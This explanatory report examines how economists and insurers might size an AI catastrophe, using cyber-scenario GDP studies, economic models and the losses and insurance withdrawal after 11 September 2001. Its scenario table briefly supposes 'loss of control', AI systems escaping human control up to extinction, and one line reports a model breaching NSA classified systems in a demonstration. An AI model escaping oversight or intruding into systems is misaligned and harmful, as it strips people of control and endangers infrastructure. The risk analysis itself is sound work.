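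CyberCube sells analytics, Gallagher Re arranges reinsurance, and AXA XL sells policies, so a large estimate of AI losses would be good for their business. They haven't published one, which suggests that the modelling isn't ready, though some of them may keep their estimates for paying clients. Trout and colleagues want modellers to go beyond narratives and estimate, for instance, the loss that AI would cause in the worst year out of 100 or 250, as others have done for cyber catastrophes.

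### A ladder of scenarios

Until such models exist, the size of an AI catastrophe can only be estimated to an order of magnitude. The figures in this table come from comparable events or from the $50 billion threshold for societal-scale risks.

| Scenario | Direct damage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outage at a major AI provider | Billions to tens of billions of dollars | The CrowdStrike estimates of Parametrix and of Trout and colleagues |
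| Widespread agent error | Up to tens of billions | Trout and colleagues expect failures caused by reliance on a few suppliers to stay below $50 billion |
| Attack on infrastructure | More than $50 billion, perhaps hundreds of billions | Trout and colleagues class it as societal-scale |
| Pandemic-scale harm | About $10 trillion | US health losses from COVID-19 |
| Loss of control | More than $50 billion, with no meaningful upper limit | Trout and colleagues class it as societal-scale; the extreme case is human extinction |

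The figure for a provider outage has the best support, since something similar has happened. Widespread agent error has no published estimate and no close precedent. If 200,000 businesses used agents built on the same faulty model, and each lost $50,000 before anyone noticed, the damage would be $10 billion. It would reach $100 billion only if the average loss were $500,000, which might happen if the agents handled large payments or the error went unnoticed for months. These inputs are invented, but they show that the damage depends on how much authority businesses give their agents and how soon they detect a mistake.

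The figure of "more than $50 billion" for an attack on infrastructure is a category rather than a calculated cost. There is some evidence that AI could make such attacks easier. According to Trout and colleagues, the head of the US National Security Agency told senators that in a demonstration Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. But breaking into a system does not necessarily cause damage, and the cost would depend on what stopped working and for how long. Published cyberattack scenarios include estimates of such costs, mostly as lost GDP.

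Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Dollar figures are of little help here because the outcomes range from a system escaping for a week and disrupting a few networks, which might belong near the bottom of the table, to human extinction, which no sum could describe.

An event with $100 billion of direct damage would therefore be slightly larger than the failures that Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover. Damage on that scale would take an exceptionally long or well-hidden failure at a major supplier, or a serious but far from extreme attack on infrastructure. Neither has happened, though neither would require an AI system much more capable than today's. $100 billion is a plausible assumption for a worst case, but no published work shows how likely it is.

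### How deaths dominate the largest figures

The jump in the table from hundreds of billions of dollars to $10 trillion comes mainly from harm to people rather than property. Economists price deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. US government agencies use figures of roughly that size.

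At $10 million per death, 10,000 deaths count as $100 billion of damage, even if no buildings or computers are harmed. A million deaths count as $10 trillion. Fifty deaths, the threshold for a catastrophe in the state laws on frontier AI, count as $500 million.

Trout and colleagues use COVID-19 as a reference point because many experts fear that AI could help terrorists cause an outbreak. They put the pandemic's cost to the United States at $20 trillion, a figure that comes from a 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. More than $10 trillion of this is the cost of illness and deaths, and the rest is lost output, so looking only at GDP would miss more than half of the cost.

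The figure for health losses of this kind measures how much people value being alive, not money that anyone has lost or will receive. It also differs from what a court might award. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the current lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, because the defendants are wealthy and the victims were young.

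The value assigned to each life can also change a comparison between disasters. For the attacks of September 11, 2001, Trout and colleagues count $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for property. About 3,000 people died, so each death counts for less than $5 million. At $10 million each, the loss of life would be about $30 billion, and the direct damage would rise from $56 billion to $72 billion. This change alone would lower the loss multiple.

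Trout and colleagues do not divide their own $100 billion figure between lives and property. An estimate of lost output has to start with what stops working, because ten thousand deaths and a wrecked power grid might be assigned the same dollar value, but the grid failure would stop far more production.

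## How do modellers turn a scenario into a figure for lost output?

Economists can use a *GDP-at-risk study* to estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened. They describe an imaginary disaster in detail, estimate how much it would disrupt production and spending, and use a model of the economy to compare output with and without it. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies has done several of these studies on cyberattacks, some with Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Trout and colleagues cite the scenarios from two of these studies for their figure of several trillion dollars.

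### From a blackout to a GDP figure

Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015) explains the method in more detail than the other report. The Cambridge researchers began by writing a scenario in which unknown attackers slip malicious software into the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. Several months later, on a July day, the attackers make 50 generators burn out, and 93 million people lose power across 15 states and Washington, DC.

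The researchers then decided what would stop and for how long. In the standard version, half the region has power again within three days, while some districts wait up to two weeks. They added up these partial outages in *outage-days*, counting a day with half the region dark as half an outage-day. The standard version has 3.78 outage-days, and two harsher versions have 8.08 and 13.83.

Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) estimates the direct loss from a blackout by pricing the electricity that customers went without. In the standard version of the scenario, shops and wholesalers lose 0.387 billion kilowatt-hours at $37.08 each, or $14.35 billion. Repeating the calculation for every industry and for households gives a total of $60.9 billion. The prices come from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria because, according to the appendix, no equally detailed American figures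 existed. The cost per kilowatt-hour generally falls as an outage goes on, but the survey values stop at 48 hours. The modellers applied the 48-hour price to the whole blackout, which probably overstates the direct loss.

The next step was to express the blackout as *shocks*, which are changes to the inputs of an economic model. The researchers assumed that consumption and labour productivity fall by half wherever the power is out. The region holds 29.5 percent of the US population and a quarter lasts about 91 days, so the national shock for one quarter is:

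0.295 × 0.5 × (3.78 ÷ 91) = 0.61 percent

Exports from the region stop completely, which lowers national exports by 1.32 percent. The researchers also assumed that confidence falls by 5 percent in the standard version and by 10 and 20 percent in the harsher ones. They give no calculation for these round numbers.

Finally, they fed the shocks into a model of the world economy from the forecasting company Oxford Economics. The model produces a new path for output, and subtracting it from the baseline gives a five-year GDP at risk of $243 billion for the standard version. Output returns to its baseline within three years.

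That $243 billion already includes the production lost while the power is out, so adding the $60.9 billion would count some losses twice. Dividing $243 billion by $60.9 billion gives a loss multiple of 4.0. The wrecked generators, for which insurers pay about $0.6 billion, cost too little to affect it. The multiple rises to 4.2 in the middle version and 4.6 in the extreme one. Lloyd's attributes the rise to businesses moving away and foreign investors going elsewhere in a long blackout. But the assumed fall in confidence also quadruples, from 5 to 20 percent, while outage-days rise 3.7-fold, so part of the increase may come from the assumptions.

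The multiple is also less reliable than it looks, because the researchers calculated the direct loss and lost GDP separately. Both start from the same outage-days, but the direct loss is not an input to the economic model. If the Austrian prices were twice as high as they should be, the true direct loss would be about $30 billion and the multiple would rise to 8, but lost GDP would not change.

A British version of the study gives similar results. ITRC, an infrastructure research consortium, reports direct losses of £11.6 billion to £85.5 billion and GDP losses of £49 billion to £442 billion. The GDP losses are 4.2 times the direct losses at the low end and 5.2 times at the high end. This is weak confirmation, because the same Cambridge centre led the work and used much the same method.

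### Input-output models

The choice of economic model can matter as much as the shocks. Three types are common, and they differ mainly in how easily firms and households can adapt.

An *input-output model* is built on a table of what each industry buys from the others. Take an economy with two industries, software and manufacturing, and these invented figures:

| Purchases per $1 of output | By software companies | By manufacturers |
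|---|---|---|
| Software | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Manufactured goods | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Call this table of numbers *A*. If *x* is the output of each industry and *f* is what final customers buy, output has to cover both the industries' own needs and the customers' purchases, so x = Ax + f. Solving for output gives:

x = (I − A)^−1 f

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. With the figures above, the formula becomes two ordinary equations:

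software output = 1.5 × final demand for software + 0.5 × final demand for manufactures

manufacturing output = 1.0 × final demand for software + 2.0 × final demand for manufactures

Suppose customers buy $40 billion of software and $60 billion of manufactures. Software companies then produce $90 billion and manufacturers $160 billion. Each industry spends 60 cents of every dollar on inputs, and the other 40 cents is value added, so GDP is 40 percent of $250 billion, or $100 billion.

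If customers lose trust in software and buy $10 billion less of it, software output falls by $15 billion and manufacturing output by $10 billion. Total sales drop by $25 billion, but GDP drops by only $10 billion. Of that, $4 billion is the software companies' first-round loss, the value added in the cancelled orders, so the multiple is 2.5 ($10 billion divided by $4 billion). Dividing the whole fall in sales by $4 billion would give a multiple of 6.25, but this wrongly compares sales with value added.

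An input-output model assumes that producers need their inputs in fixed proportions. A manufacturer that needs 20 cents of software for each dollar of output can't produce the same amount with 10 cents, so if every user lost half of its software, all production would halve. That may be roughly right on the first day of an outage, but it is much too pessimistic for a failure that lasts months, because people find other ways to work.

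### Computable general equilibrium models

In a *computable general equilibrium* (CGE) model, prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. When software becomes scarce, its price rises. Users who gain little from it stop buying, which leaves more for those who need it badly. Companies also replace some of it with staff or other tools.

A common way to represent this substitution is a Cobb-Douglas production function. For a factory that spends 20 percent of its costs on software, it is:

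output = software^0.2 × other inputs^0.8

If every quantity is set to 1 before the failure, and half the software then disappears while the other inputs stay the same, output falls to 0.5^0.2, or 0.87. The factory loses 13 percent of its production, compared with 50 percent under the fixed recipe. If substitution is half as easy (an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1), it loses 17 percent. Because software is now scarcer, the factory would pay 74 percent more for an extra unit when the elasticity is 1 and nearly three times as much when it is 0.5, which gives rival suppliers a strong reason to offer replacements.

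These sums apply to one factory, but the same adjustments happen throughout a CGE model, and they can shrink the estimated loss a great deal, sometimes too much. Modellers often assume that workers who lose one job soon find another and that buyers can switch suppliers without delay. This is a fair approximation over two years but not over two weeks. For example, a hospital whose scheduling system has just failed can't hire and train clerks that afternoon.

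### Macroeconometric models

A *macroeconometric model* uses equations estimated from past data on how spending, employment, prices and interest rates have moved together. In such a model, demand can stay too low for years and leave workers unemployed, which makes it the natural choice for estimating the output lost when fear reduces spending.

A modeller can introduce a loss of confidence by lowering what households spend at a given income, or a market shock by forcing share prices down by, say, 10 percent. The rest of the model then reacts. Suppose frightened households cut their spending by $100 billion. Companies sell less and reduce pay and jobs, and each dollar of lost income lowers spending by another 40 cents. The total is:

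$100 billion + $40 billion + $16 billion + … = $100 billion ÷ (1 − 0.4) = $167 billion

A full model also has brakes, such as cuts in interest rates, that offset part of the fall.

The weakness of these models is that their equations describe ordinary times and past recessions, and there are no data for the conditions that a very large or unfamiliar shock would create. When the modeller chooses the fall in confidence, the model can show its effects but not whether it would happen.

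The Cambridge studies of 2014 and 2015 both used the Oxford Economics model. The Cambridge team called it a CGE model in 2014, but economists usually class it as macroeconometric. In a standard CGE model, falling prices and wages bring people back into work, so a temporary loss of confidence would reduce total output far less than in a macroeconometric one.

### Sybil, a hidden fault in shared software

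The second study that Trout and colleagues cite is closer to an AI failure, because it involves no explosions. *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes a fictional company, Sybil, that makes the world's leading database software. An employee secretly alters the code so that some calculations are wrong by up to 10 percent, and customers install the altered version as a routine upgrade. The errors depend on each computer's serial number, so support staff usually can't reproduce a problem on another machine.

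Sybil finds the fault only after fifteen months. By then the bad figures have spread into designs, prices, accounts and backups. Sybil can repair its software, but nobody knows which of the old data to trust. Ruffle and colleagues call the result an "information malaise", in which companies, investors and consumers lose faith in computers generally.

To find the exposed industries, the modellers took 600 large companies, which account for about a quarter of world GDP, and scored each industry's dependence on databases from 1 to 10. Mining scores 1, because a company can still dig without a database. Drug makers score 9, because corrupted trial data could put a harmful medicine on sale. The modellers then multiplied each score by the share of the industry that uses Sybil and by company revenue to estimate how badly each country would suffer.

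But these scores determine only which countries suffer more than the average. The size of the average shock is a judgement. Ruffle and colleagues chose how far productivity, share prices and consumption would fall, and ran the model with four versions:

| Version | Size of shocks | Time before discovery | World GDP at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, standard | 1 | 15 months | $4.5 trillion |
| S2 | 1.5 | 15 months | $7.4 trillion |
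| S3 | 1.75 | 15 months | $8.8 trillion |
| X1, extreme | 1.75 | 24 months | $15.0 trillion |

Making the shocks 50 percent larger raises the loss by 64 percent. Leaving the fault undiscovered for nine more months, with shocks of the same size, raises it by 70 percent. Finding the fault early therefore avoids several trillion dollars of lost output in this scenario.

The largest figure is questionable because the extreme version of the scenario leaves US consumer prices a third below their baseline. The financial crisis of 2007–2008, which Ruffle and colleagues estimate cost $20 trillion, caused no fall in prices close to that size. The extreme shocks may have pushed the model well outside the range in which its equations work.

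The study gives no total for direct losses, and therefore no loss multiple. It also gives no total for insured losses, though insurers in its scenario pay less than 1 percent of companies' direct costs.

### The payments attack

In October 2023, Lloyd's (2023) published a third scenario with the Cambridge centre, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion of this, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

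In Lloyd's *Illuminating cyber crime*, the attack again arrives through a software update, when hackers plant malicious code in programs that financial companies use to verify payments. Customers can't pay, banks can't clear payments, and lending between banks stops. In the mildest of the scenario's three versions, important systems stop working. In the middle one, self-spreading malware disables businesses and exposes their data. In the worst, transaction records and their backups are corrupt, and nobody can be sure who owns what.

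The $3.5 trillion figure is an average of the three versions' costs, weighted by their probabilities. The mildest version, at $2.2 trillion, has 84 percent of the weight, and the worst costs $16 trillion. Lloyd's release doesn't give the middle figure, but the published average implies about $9 trillion. If the United States bore the same share of the worst version as it does of the average, roughly a third, it would lose about $5 trillion. That is the scale of loss claimed for an AI catastrophe, and Lloyd's considers the worst version a 1-in-1,000-year event.

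The release's probabilities are confusing. It gives the mildest version a 3.32 percent chance of happening in the next five years, which would mean about once in 150 years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event.

Lloyd's says it measures shocks against a baseline forecast of GDP. It gives no direct loss for the payments attack, so we can't calculate a multiple for this study either. It also gives no insured loss, but *Cyber attack*, its page on the role of insurance, puts worldwide cyber premiums in 2022 at about $9.2 billion. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of the $3.5 trillion loss, so insurers could pay for very little of it.

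The three studies side by side:

| Scenario | Direct loss | Insured loss | GDP at risk over five years | Loss multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, standard (US) | $60.9 billion | $21.4 billion | $243 billion | 4.0 |
| Blackout, middle (US) | $130.2 billion | $40.0 billion | $544 billion | 4.2 |
| Blackout, extreme (US) | $222.8 billion | $71.1 billion | $1,024 billion | 4.6 |
| Sybil (world) | No total | No total | $4.5–15.0 trillion | Unknown |
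| Payments attack (world) | No total | No total | $3.5 trillion on average | Unknown |

### How much of the loss comes from fear?

None of the three studies reports how much output would be lost without the fall in confidence. For the blackout, though, the region's output sets an upper limit on the loss from the power cut itself. The region produces about $4.97 trillion a year, or $13.6 billion a day. If all production there stopped for 3.78 days, the loss would be $51 billion, about a fifth of the $243 billion. In the extreme version, it would be $188 billion, a little under a fifth of that version's total.

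At least four-fifths of the loss therefore falls outside the region or after power is restored. Some of this loss still has a physical cause, such as a factory in Texas running out of parts from New Jersey. The rest comes from lost confidence and the slow recovery of demand. Comparing the three versions doesn't help separate these causes, because versions with a larger blackout also have a larger fall in confidence. If the two effects simply added up, the first two versions would imply that losing confidence raises GDP, which makes no sense.

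Some equipment malfunctions in the Sybil scenario, but almost all of the modelled loss comes from assumptions about behaviour and productivity. The scenario uses share prices as a proxy for confidence, so a reader can't tell a fall in profits from a fall in trust. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* attributes the loss from the payments attack to disruption, lost productivity and weaker consumer confidence, but doesn't divide the total among them.

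Giesecke, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events*, estimated the losses from fear separately from those caused by disruption. In their scenario, a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material, goes off in downtown Los Angeles, destroying little property and killing few people. They first estimated the *resource loss*, which comes mostly from businesses that can't operate. They then estimated the *behavioural effects*, using a national survey about the imagined attack and earlier research on stigmatised property. Workers might demand higher wages to return to the area, investors higher returns and customers lower prices.

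Giesecke and colleagues put both effects into a CGE model and found that the behavioural effects could reduce the region's GDP by much more than the resource loss, because fear may linger for years after businesses can reopen. Their estimate is based on what people said they would do, which is better evidence than an assumed 5 or 20 percent fall in confidence, though people may not do what they tell a survey. Los Angeles may also lose far more than the country does, because a worker or investor who avoids the city can produce something elsewhere. Distrust of AI would not be tied to one place, so there might be no unaffected region to take up the work, though companies could go back to older methods.

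### Recovery

The total loss depends on how long output stays low as much as on how far it first falls. In a $30 trillion economy with no growth, a disaster that puts output 2 percent below its baseline initially reduces it by $0.6 trillion a year. If the gap closes steadily over three years, the total loss is half of $0.6 trillion times three, or $0.9 trillion. If it closes steadily over five years, the loss is $1.5 trillion. If the gap stays at 2 percent, the loss reaches $3 trillion by the end of the fifth year and keeps growing.

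Output recovers fairly quickly in both of the scenarios that Lloyd's published, returning to normal before the end of the third year after the blackout and by the third year after the payments attack. Engineers can see when a blackout is over, but confidence in a product that gave wrong answers for a year might take longer to return, as Ruffle and colleagues suppose in their story.

### From cyberattacks to AI

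A widely used AI model could fail much as the Sybil database does in the scenario, and fixing the model would not undo the decisions people had already made with it. The market for AI models is also concentrated, like the scenario's database market, where Sybil holds about half. The payments industry is less exposed to a shared failure. Lloyd's explains that most payments companies run their own software and may have few parts in common, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could spread through all of them.

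A modeller could also adapt the scoring method from the Sybil study by multiplying the share of each industry that uses a given AI model by a score for how badly the work would suffer without it. The score is the harder number to find, because outsiders can rarely see what a company uses a model for.

Many people could still do their jobs without AI, so substitution is easier than in a blackout, and a multiple taken from a blackout might be too high for an AI outage. Substitution will become harder as companies let those staff go.

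The cyber scenarios omit several of the reactions on which the claim of trillions in losses depends. None of the three studies includes insurance withdrawal as a cause of lost output. Insurers pay claims in these scenarios, and the blackout researchers tried to avoid modelling an attack that would lead the government to reimburse insurers. Ruffle and colleagues describe new rules after the disaster that make software 20 percent more expensive, but regulation is not one of the three shocks in their model. Neither of the older studies measures its loss against a future in which AI makes companies much more productive, so their estimates leave out the gains firms would lose by delaying adoption.

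Other Lloyd's scenarios cover parts of the problem. Lloyd's (2017) studied the failure of cloud services that many businesses share, and its estimates of the average economic loss start at $4.6 billion. Lloyd's (2024) estimated that the sudden collapse of a key industry, followed by a long stagnation, would cost the world $5.2 trillion over five years. That scenario is closer to a crash in the AI industry than to a faulty model.

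When Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026, there was still no scenario about AI itself that included a GDP figure. They asked reinsurers to develop or commission models of AI catastrophes. They also asked Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the Council of Lloyd's and the US Federal Insurance Office to commission such work or prompt others to do it.

The first steps of one are easy to sketch. Suppose that half of US output comes from companies that use the same faulty model, and that their output is 10 percent lower for 24 days. The direct loss is then close to the $100 billion in the AI claim:

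$30 trillion × 0.5 × 0.10 × (24 ÷ 365) = $99 billion

The multiples from the blackout study would give a total of about $400 billion to $450 billion. To reach $3 trillion, the modeller would have to assume a much larger reaction than in the blackout, such as output staying 2 percent below its baseline for all five years.

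## What did the economy lose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and how much came from insurance?

On September 11, 2001, terrorists killed almost 3,000 people and destroyed the World Trade Center in New York. American insurers had covered terrorism without charging for it, and they withdrew that cover over the following months. Trout and colleagues offer this as their main precedent for an AI catastrophe. They put total losses at $150 billion and direct damage at $56 billion, in 2026 dollars, which makes total losses about 2.7 times direct damage. For their claim about AI to hold, that multiple would have to be roughly 20 to 50.

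### Checking the inputs

Earlier estimates support the $56 billion that Trout and colleagues use for direct damage, which consists of $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for property. The loss-of-life figure goes back to Nanto (2004), *9/11 Terrorism*, a report for Congress that puts the lost lifetime earnings of 2,780 New York workers at $7.8 billion. Consumer prices have risen by about 85 percent since then, which brings that estimate to about $14 billion. The same adjustment raises the researcher Patricia Grossi's estimate of property losses from $22.7 billion to $42 billion. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later put the losses at $26.8 billion of physical capital and $9.7 billion of lifetime earnings in 2006 dollars, according to USC's *Study Finds Economic Impacts of 9/11 Attacks Less Than Previously Estimated* (2009). Together these come to about $60 billion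 today, close to the total that Trout and colleagues use.

The $150 billion total is harder to trace, because Trout and colleagues cite three works for it and don't say which figure they converted. The closest match is $83 billion in 2001 dollars, or about $154 billion now, in *Review of Studies of the Economic Impact of the September 11, 2001* (2002) by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO compared eight existing studies and made no estimate of its own. The $83 billion figure comes from the study it judged most comprehensive, by the New York City Partnership, a business group.

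Parts of that figure soon looked too high. The Partnership included $14.4 billion for cleanup and emergency response, with no breakdown, but New York City had spent about $825 million on attack-related costs by mid-March 2002. The early estimates also valued the lives lost at $10 billion or more. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lowered this to about $6 billion because fewer people had died than first feared.

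Other local studies had worse problems. The city comptroller estimated the cost at $90 billion to $105 billion, but used no baseline and assumed that the attacks had caused the whole slowdown that followed. The state budget office's $54 billion estimate was partly a request for federal aid and included $8 billion to stimulate New York's economy.

The $83 billion figure also comes from a study of New York City, so it probably leaves out most of the nationwide fall in air travel. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the losses to a "fear factor" among consumers, so a total that fits their account has to come from national studies.

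### What the country lost

The economists Adam Rose and Brock Blomberg brought together eight research teams to estimate the GDP lost because of the attacks, with support from the Department of Homeland Security. The teams agreed on data and assumptions, compared results and revised their models. *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks* (Rose and Blomberg, 2011) puts most of the estimates between $35 billion and $109 billion, in 2006 dollars.

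The highest figure in that range comes from Rose, Oladosu and colleagues (2009), in *The Economic Impacts of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, which the Department of Energy funded. They traced the firms the attack displaced, estimated how much less people flew, and put both effects into a computable general equilibrium model.

Two studies estimated the effect on GDP as a whole. Blomberg and Gregory Hess compared countries and years that suffered terrorism with peaceful ones, and concluded that the attacks had cut growth in US GDP per head by about half a percentage point. The economist Bryan Roberts reached a similar result from economic forecasts made at the time. Forecasters had published a baseline before the attacks, so he didn't have to reconstruct one with hindsight. But his estimate reflects the effect they expected the attacks to have, and it covers only 2001.

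Werling and Horst (2009), in *Macroeconomic and Industry Impacts of 9/11*, argue for measuring the losses over a longer period. They estimate an average loss of $94 billion for 2001 and 2002, but a net loss of about $35 billion for the six years to 2006, which suggests that later growth made up for much of the early shortfall. Their six-year figure is the nearest equivalent to the five-year GDP at risk in the AI claim.

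To turn these estimates into loss multiples, direct damage has to be in the same dollars. It consists of $36.5 billion of lost capital and lifetime earnings, plus $12 billion of production that the displaced firms lost while they moved, or $48.5 billion in all. The estimates of lost GDP should already include the $12 billion. For Rose and colleagues, the multiple is therefore:

($36.5 billion + $109 billion) ÷ $48.5 billion = 3.0

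| Estimate | Method | Period | Lost GDP, 2006 dollars | Loss multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werling and Horst, net | Industry-level model of the economy | 2001–2006 | $35 billion | 1.5 |
| Roberts | Forecasts made at the time | 2001 | $56 billion | 1.9 |
| Blomberg and Hess | Comparison across countries | 2001 | $58 billion | 1.9 |
| Werling and Horst, average | Industry-level model of the economy | 2001–2002 | $94 billion | 2.7 |
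| Rose and colleagues | Equilibrium model | 2001–2002 | $109 billion | 3.0 |

Rose and colleagues put the total at $145.5 billion, or almost $240 billion in 2026 dollars. The $150 billion that Trout and colleagues use may therefore be too low for the country as a whole, but the multiple hardly changes.

The main difficulty is separating the effects of the attacks from those of the recession that had begun in March 2001. A team led by Peter Gordon could not separate them, and put the loss from the attacks at between zero and $549 billion. Even at the top of that range, which includes everything the economy lost in the recession, the multiple is only 12. Three New York agencies used later data to revise their estimates of lost tax revenue, and the new figures were generally lower, according to GAO's *September 11* (2005). One of the agencies found that the recession had caused more of the loss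 than it first thought.

Counting the wars that followed would make the total much higher. Rose and Blomberg treat spending to prevent more attacks as a cost of September 11, but they leave open whether the invasion of Iraq was mainly a reaction to the attacks. They cite a 2002 forecast by the economist William Nordhaus that a war in Iraq would cost the United States between $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade. Adding the upper figure would push the multiple above 40. But military spending is part of GDP, so this would not be the kind of lost output that Trout and colleagues predict for AI.

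### Firms that moved and people who stopped flying

The attack drove 1,134 firms with 114,126 workers out of their offices, according to Wilson Quarterly's *The Cost of 911*. If none of the firms had been able to work elsewhere, they would have lost about $43 billion of output. About 95 percent moved fairly quickly, which reduced the loss to $12 billion. Almost 88 percent of the workers worked for firms that found other space in Manhattan, and the firms that closed had employed only 4,511 people. The disruption cost the rest of the economy another $14 billion.

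Fear of flying did far more harm, as Americans flew less for almost two years. After allowing for a decline that had begun before the attacks, Rose and colleagues attribute $50 billion of lost output to reduced air travel and tourism, and another $60 billion to the effects on other industries. Nanto reports that travel and tourism had about 270,000 fewer jobs in 2002 than in 2001, though the recession contributed to that.

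These components add up to $136 billion, but Rose and Blomberg give the total as $109 billion and don't explain the gap. Their statement that fear caused more than 80 percent of the loss fits the larger figure, since $110 billion is 81 percent of $136 billion. Using $136 billion would raise the multiple from 3.0 to 3.6.

The share due to fear is also less certain than it looks. New security checks made flying slower, which would have put off some passengers who weren't afraid. People who cancelled a holiday could spend the money on other things, and Nanto thinks they spent most of it. An equilibrium model should account for this spending, but the result depends on how easily workers and spending can move between industries in the model.

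None of the components is a loss caused by a lack of insurance. Trout and colleagues therefore have good support for saying that fear caused most of the damage. They write that insurers' retreat "certainly didn't help", but they have no figure for how much it contributed.

### How terrorism cover disappeared

Before the attacks, insurance contracts normally covered terrorism, according to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2001). Insurers thought the risk so small that they didn't price it separately, so they had collected no premiums for the claims when they came. This was much like silent cover for AI.

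Insured property losses were put at $16.6 billion in an early count, and the figure had risen to $20.3 billion by June 2002, Insurance Journal (2002) reports. Business interruption, liability and other claims brought the total to about $33 billion, according to The Fiscal Times. That is more than three-quarters of the direct damage, a much larger share than insurers were expected to pay after the CrowdStrike outage. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the insured losses, Claims Journal (2009) reports.

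Aviation insurers reacted first. Within about a week of the attacks, they gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling war-risk cover, which pays for damage from war, hijacking and terrorism. They then offered much less cover at higher prices. Banks and leasing companies usually require war-risk cover, so many aircraft would have been grounded without help.

Before the end of September, Congress approved a $15 billion emergency package for the airlines, and the US government took on part of their war risk. The European Union allowed its members to pay for their airlines' cover or guarantee it themselves. Trout and colleagues are wrong to write that unmet insurance requirements grounded commercial aviation. Federal officials closed American airspace on September 11 for security reasons, and governments prevented the second grounding that insurers threatened.

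The rescue kept planes insured but didn't bring back enough passengers to fill them. Airlines lost $7 billion in 2001, and several later went bankrupt. Their losses are evidence that fear and a weak economy can harm an industry even when it still has insurance.

Cover for buildings took longer to disappear. Hillman (2002), a director at GAO, described the process to Congress in *Terrorism Insurance*. Reinsurers could change their terms freely because no American regulator approves their contracts. Most contracts came up for renewal at the start of January 2002, and few of the new ones covered terrorism. Insurers that sold policies to businesses then faced the whole risk.

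Those insurers needed permission to change most policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for the industry, asked every state to approve a terrorism exclusion under which insurers would pay nothing if an attack caused more than $25 million of damage in total. By February 22, 2002, 45 states had approved it. Many regulators told GAO that they did so mainly to keep insurers solvent, since a loss of $25 million could threaten 886 of them.

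Insurers still could not apply the exclusion to many policies. California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, which together have more than 35 percent of the commercial market, had not approved it. Nearly all states required insurance for injured workers to pay whatever the cause, and about 30 had a similar rule for fires. Insurers also generally had to wait until a policy was renewed to add the exclusion, so they could remain exposed for up to a year after losing their own reinsurance.

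### Loans without insurance

The problem spread from insurance to property because mortgage lenders usually require borrowers to insure the building against all risks. One developer owned more than a hundred buildings on the East Coast and had mortgages with over 30 lenders. It had been paying $1 million a year for $300 million of cover on each property. Renewing the policy would cost $5 million and exclude terrorism. The only separate terrorism policy on offer cost another $1.1 million and paid at most $75 million, which was not enough to replace any of its buildings. The firm told GAO that it would be in technical default on its loans when the old policy expired.

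Some lenders tried to make borrowers pay for terrorism cover. The owners of a large shopping mall in the Midwest renewed their policy without it because they could find none. Their lender bought a $100 million terrorism policy and billed them $750,000. The owners obtained a temporary court order that stopped the lender from collecting.

Lenders and insurers could refuse new projects more easily. A contractor in New York wanted to build a 30-storey apartment block, and typically hired 500 construction workers for a project of that kind. Its bank would not lend without terrorism cover, and no insurer would sell it any.

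Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks. The act required insurers to offer terrorism cover again. In return, the government promised to pay 90 percent of each insurer's insured losses above a deductible, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year. Insurers paid nothing in advance for this backstop. Trout and colleagues call the arrangement a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encouraged moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay.

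Prices had begun to ease in 2002, and the Act helped bring them down. With the government sharing the risk, terrorism coverage accounted for about 4.36 percent of what owners paid for property insurance. Nanto's summary chart shows this as a 5 percent increase in premiums, and Trout and colleagues cite that 5 percent as the increase that followed the attacks. The figure is a poor guide to prices before the Act, when the East Coast developer faced a fivefold increase for a policy that didn't cover terrorism.

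### What the missing cover cost

Hillman told Congress that insurers' withdrawal could slow the recovery, but that its effect on the whole economy was still unclear. He gave no total. His evidence came from interviews with owners, lenders and brokers, many of whom would speak only anonymously. GAO could not verify each account, although the interviewees gave consistent reasons. Property owners and lenders also had a stake in a federal programme.

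Many of his cases involve existing buildings, where a failed deal reduces output much less than an abandoned construction project does. One buyer had budgeted $750,000 a year to insure a building and received a quote of $6 million for terrorism alone. The sale collapsed, which hurt the buyer and probably the seller, but the building could still earn its $75 million a year in rent. With the New York apartment block, the economy loses production if nobody builds it.

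The best-known estimate of the national cost is a 2004 forecast by the economists Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Deal, *The Economic Effects of Federal Participation in Terrorism Risk*. They calculated that if Congress let the Act expire, by 2008 GDP would be $53 billion (0.4 percent) lower and there would be 326,000 fewer jobs, even without another attack. Insurance trade associations that wanted the Act renewed paid for the study, and Hubbard had been President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser when Congress passed the Act.

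The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress and is not part of the insurance industry, reached a less alarming conclusion. Its report *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (2005) found that the Act had little measurable effect on office construction, construction jobs or large banks' lending for commercial building. If a lack of cover had been holding back many projects, construction should have picked up when cover returned. Places such as Manhattan could still have had trouble that doesn't show up in national figures. But developers had another reason to build fewer offices, because the collapse of technology companies had left many empty.

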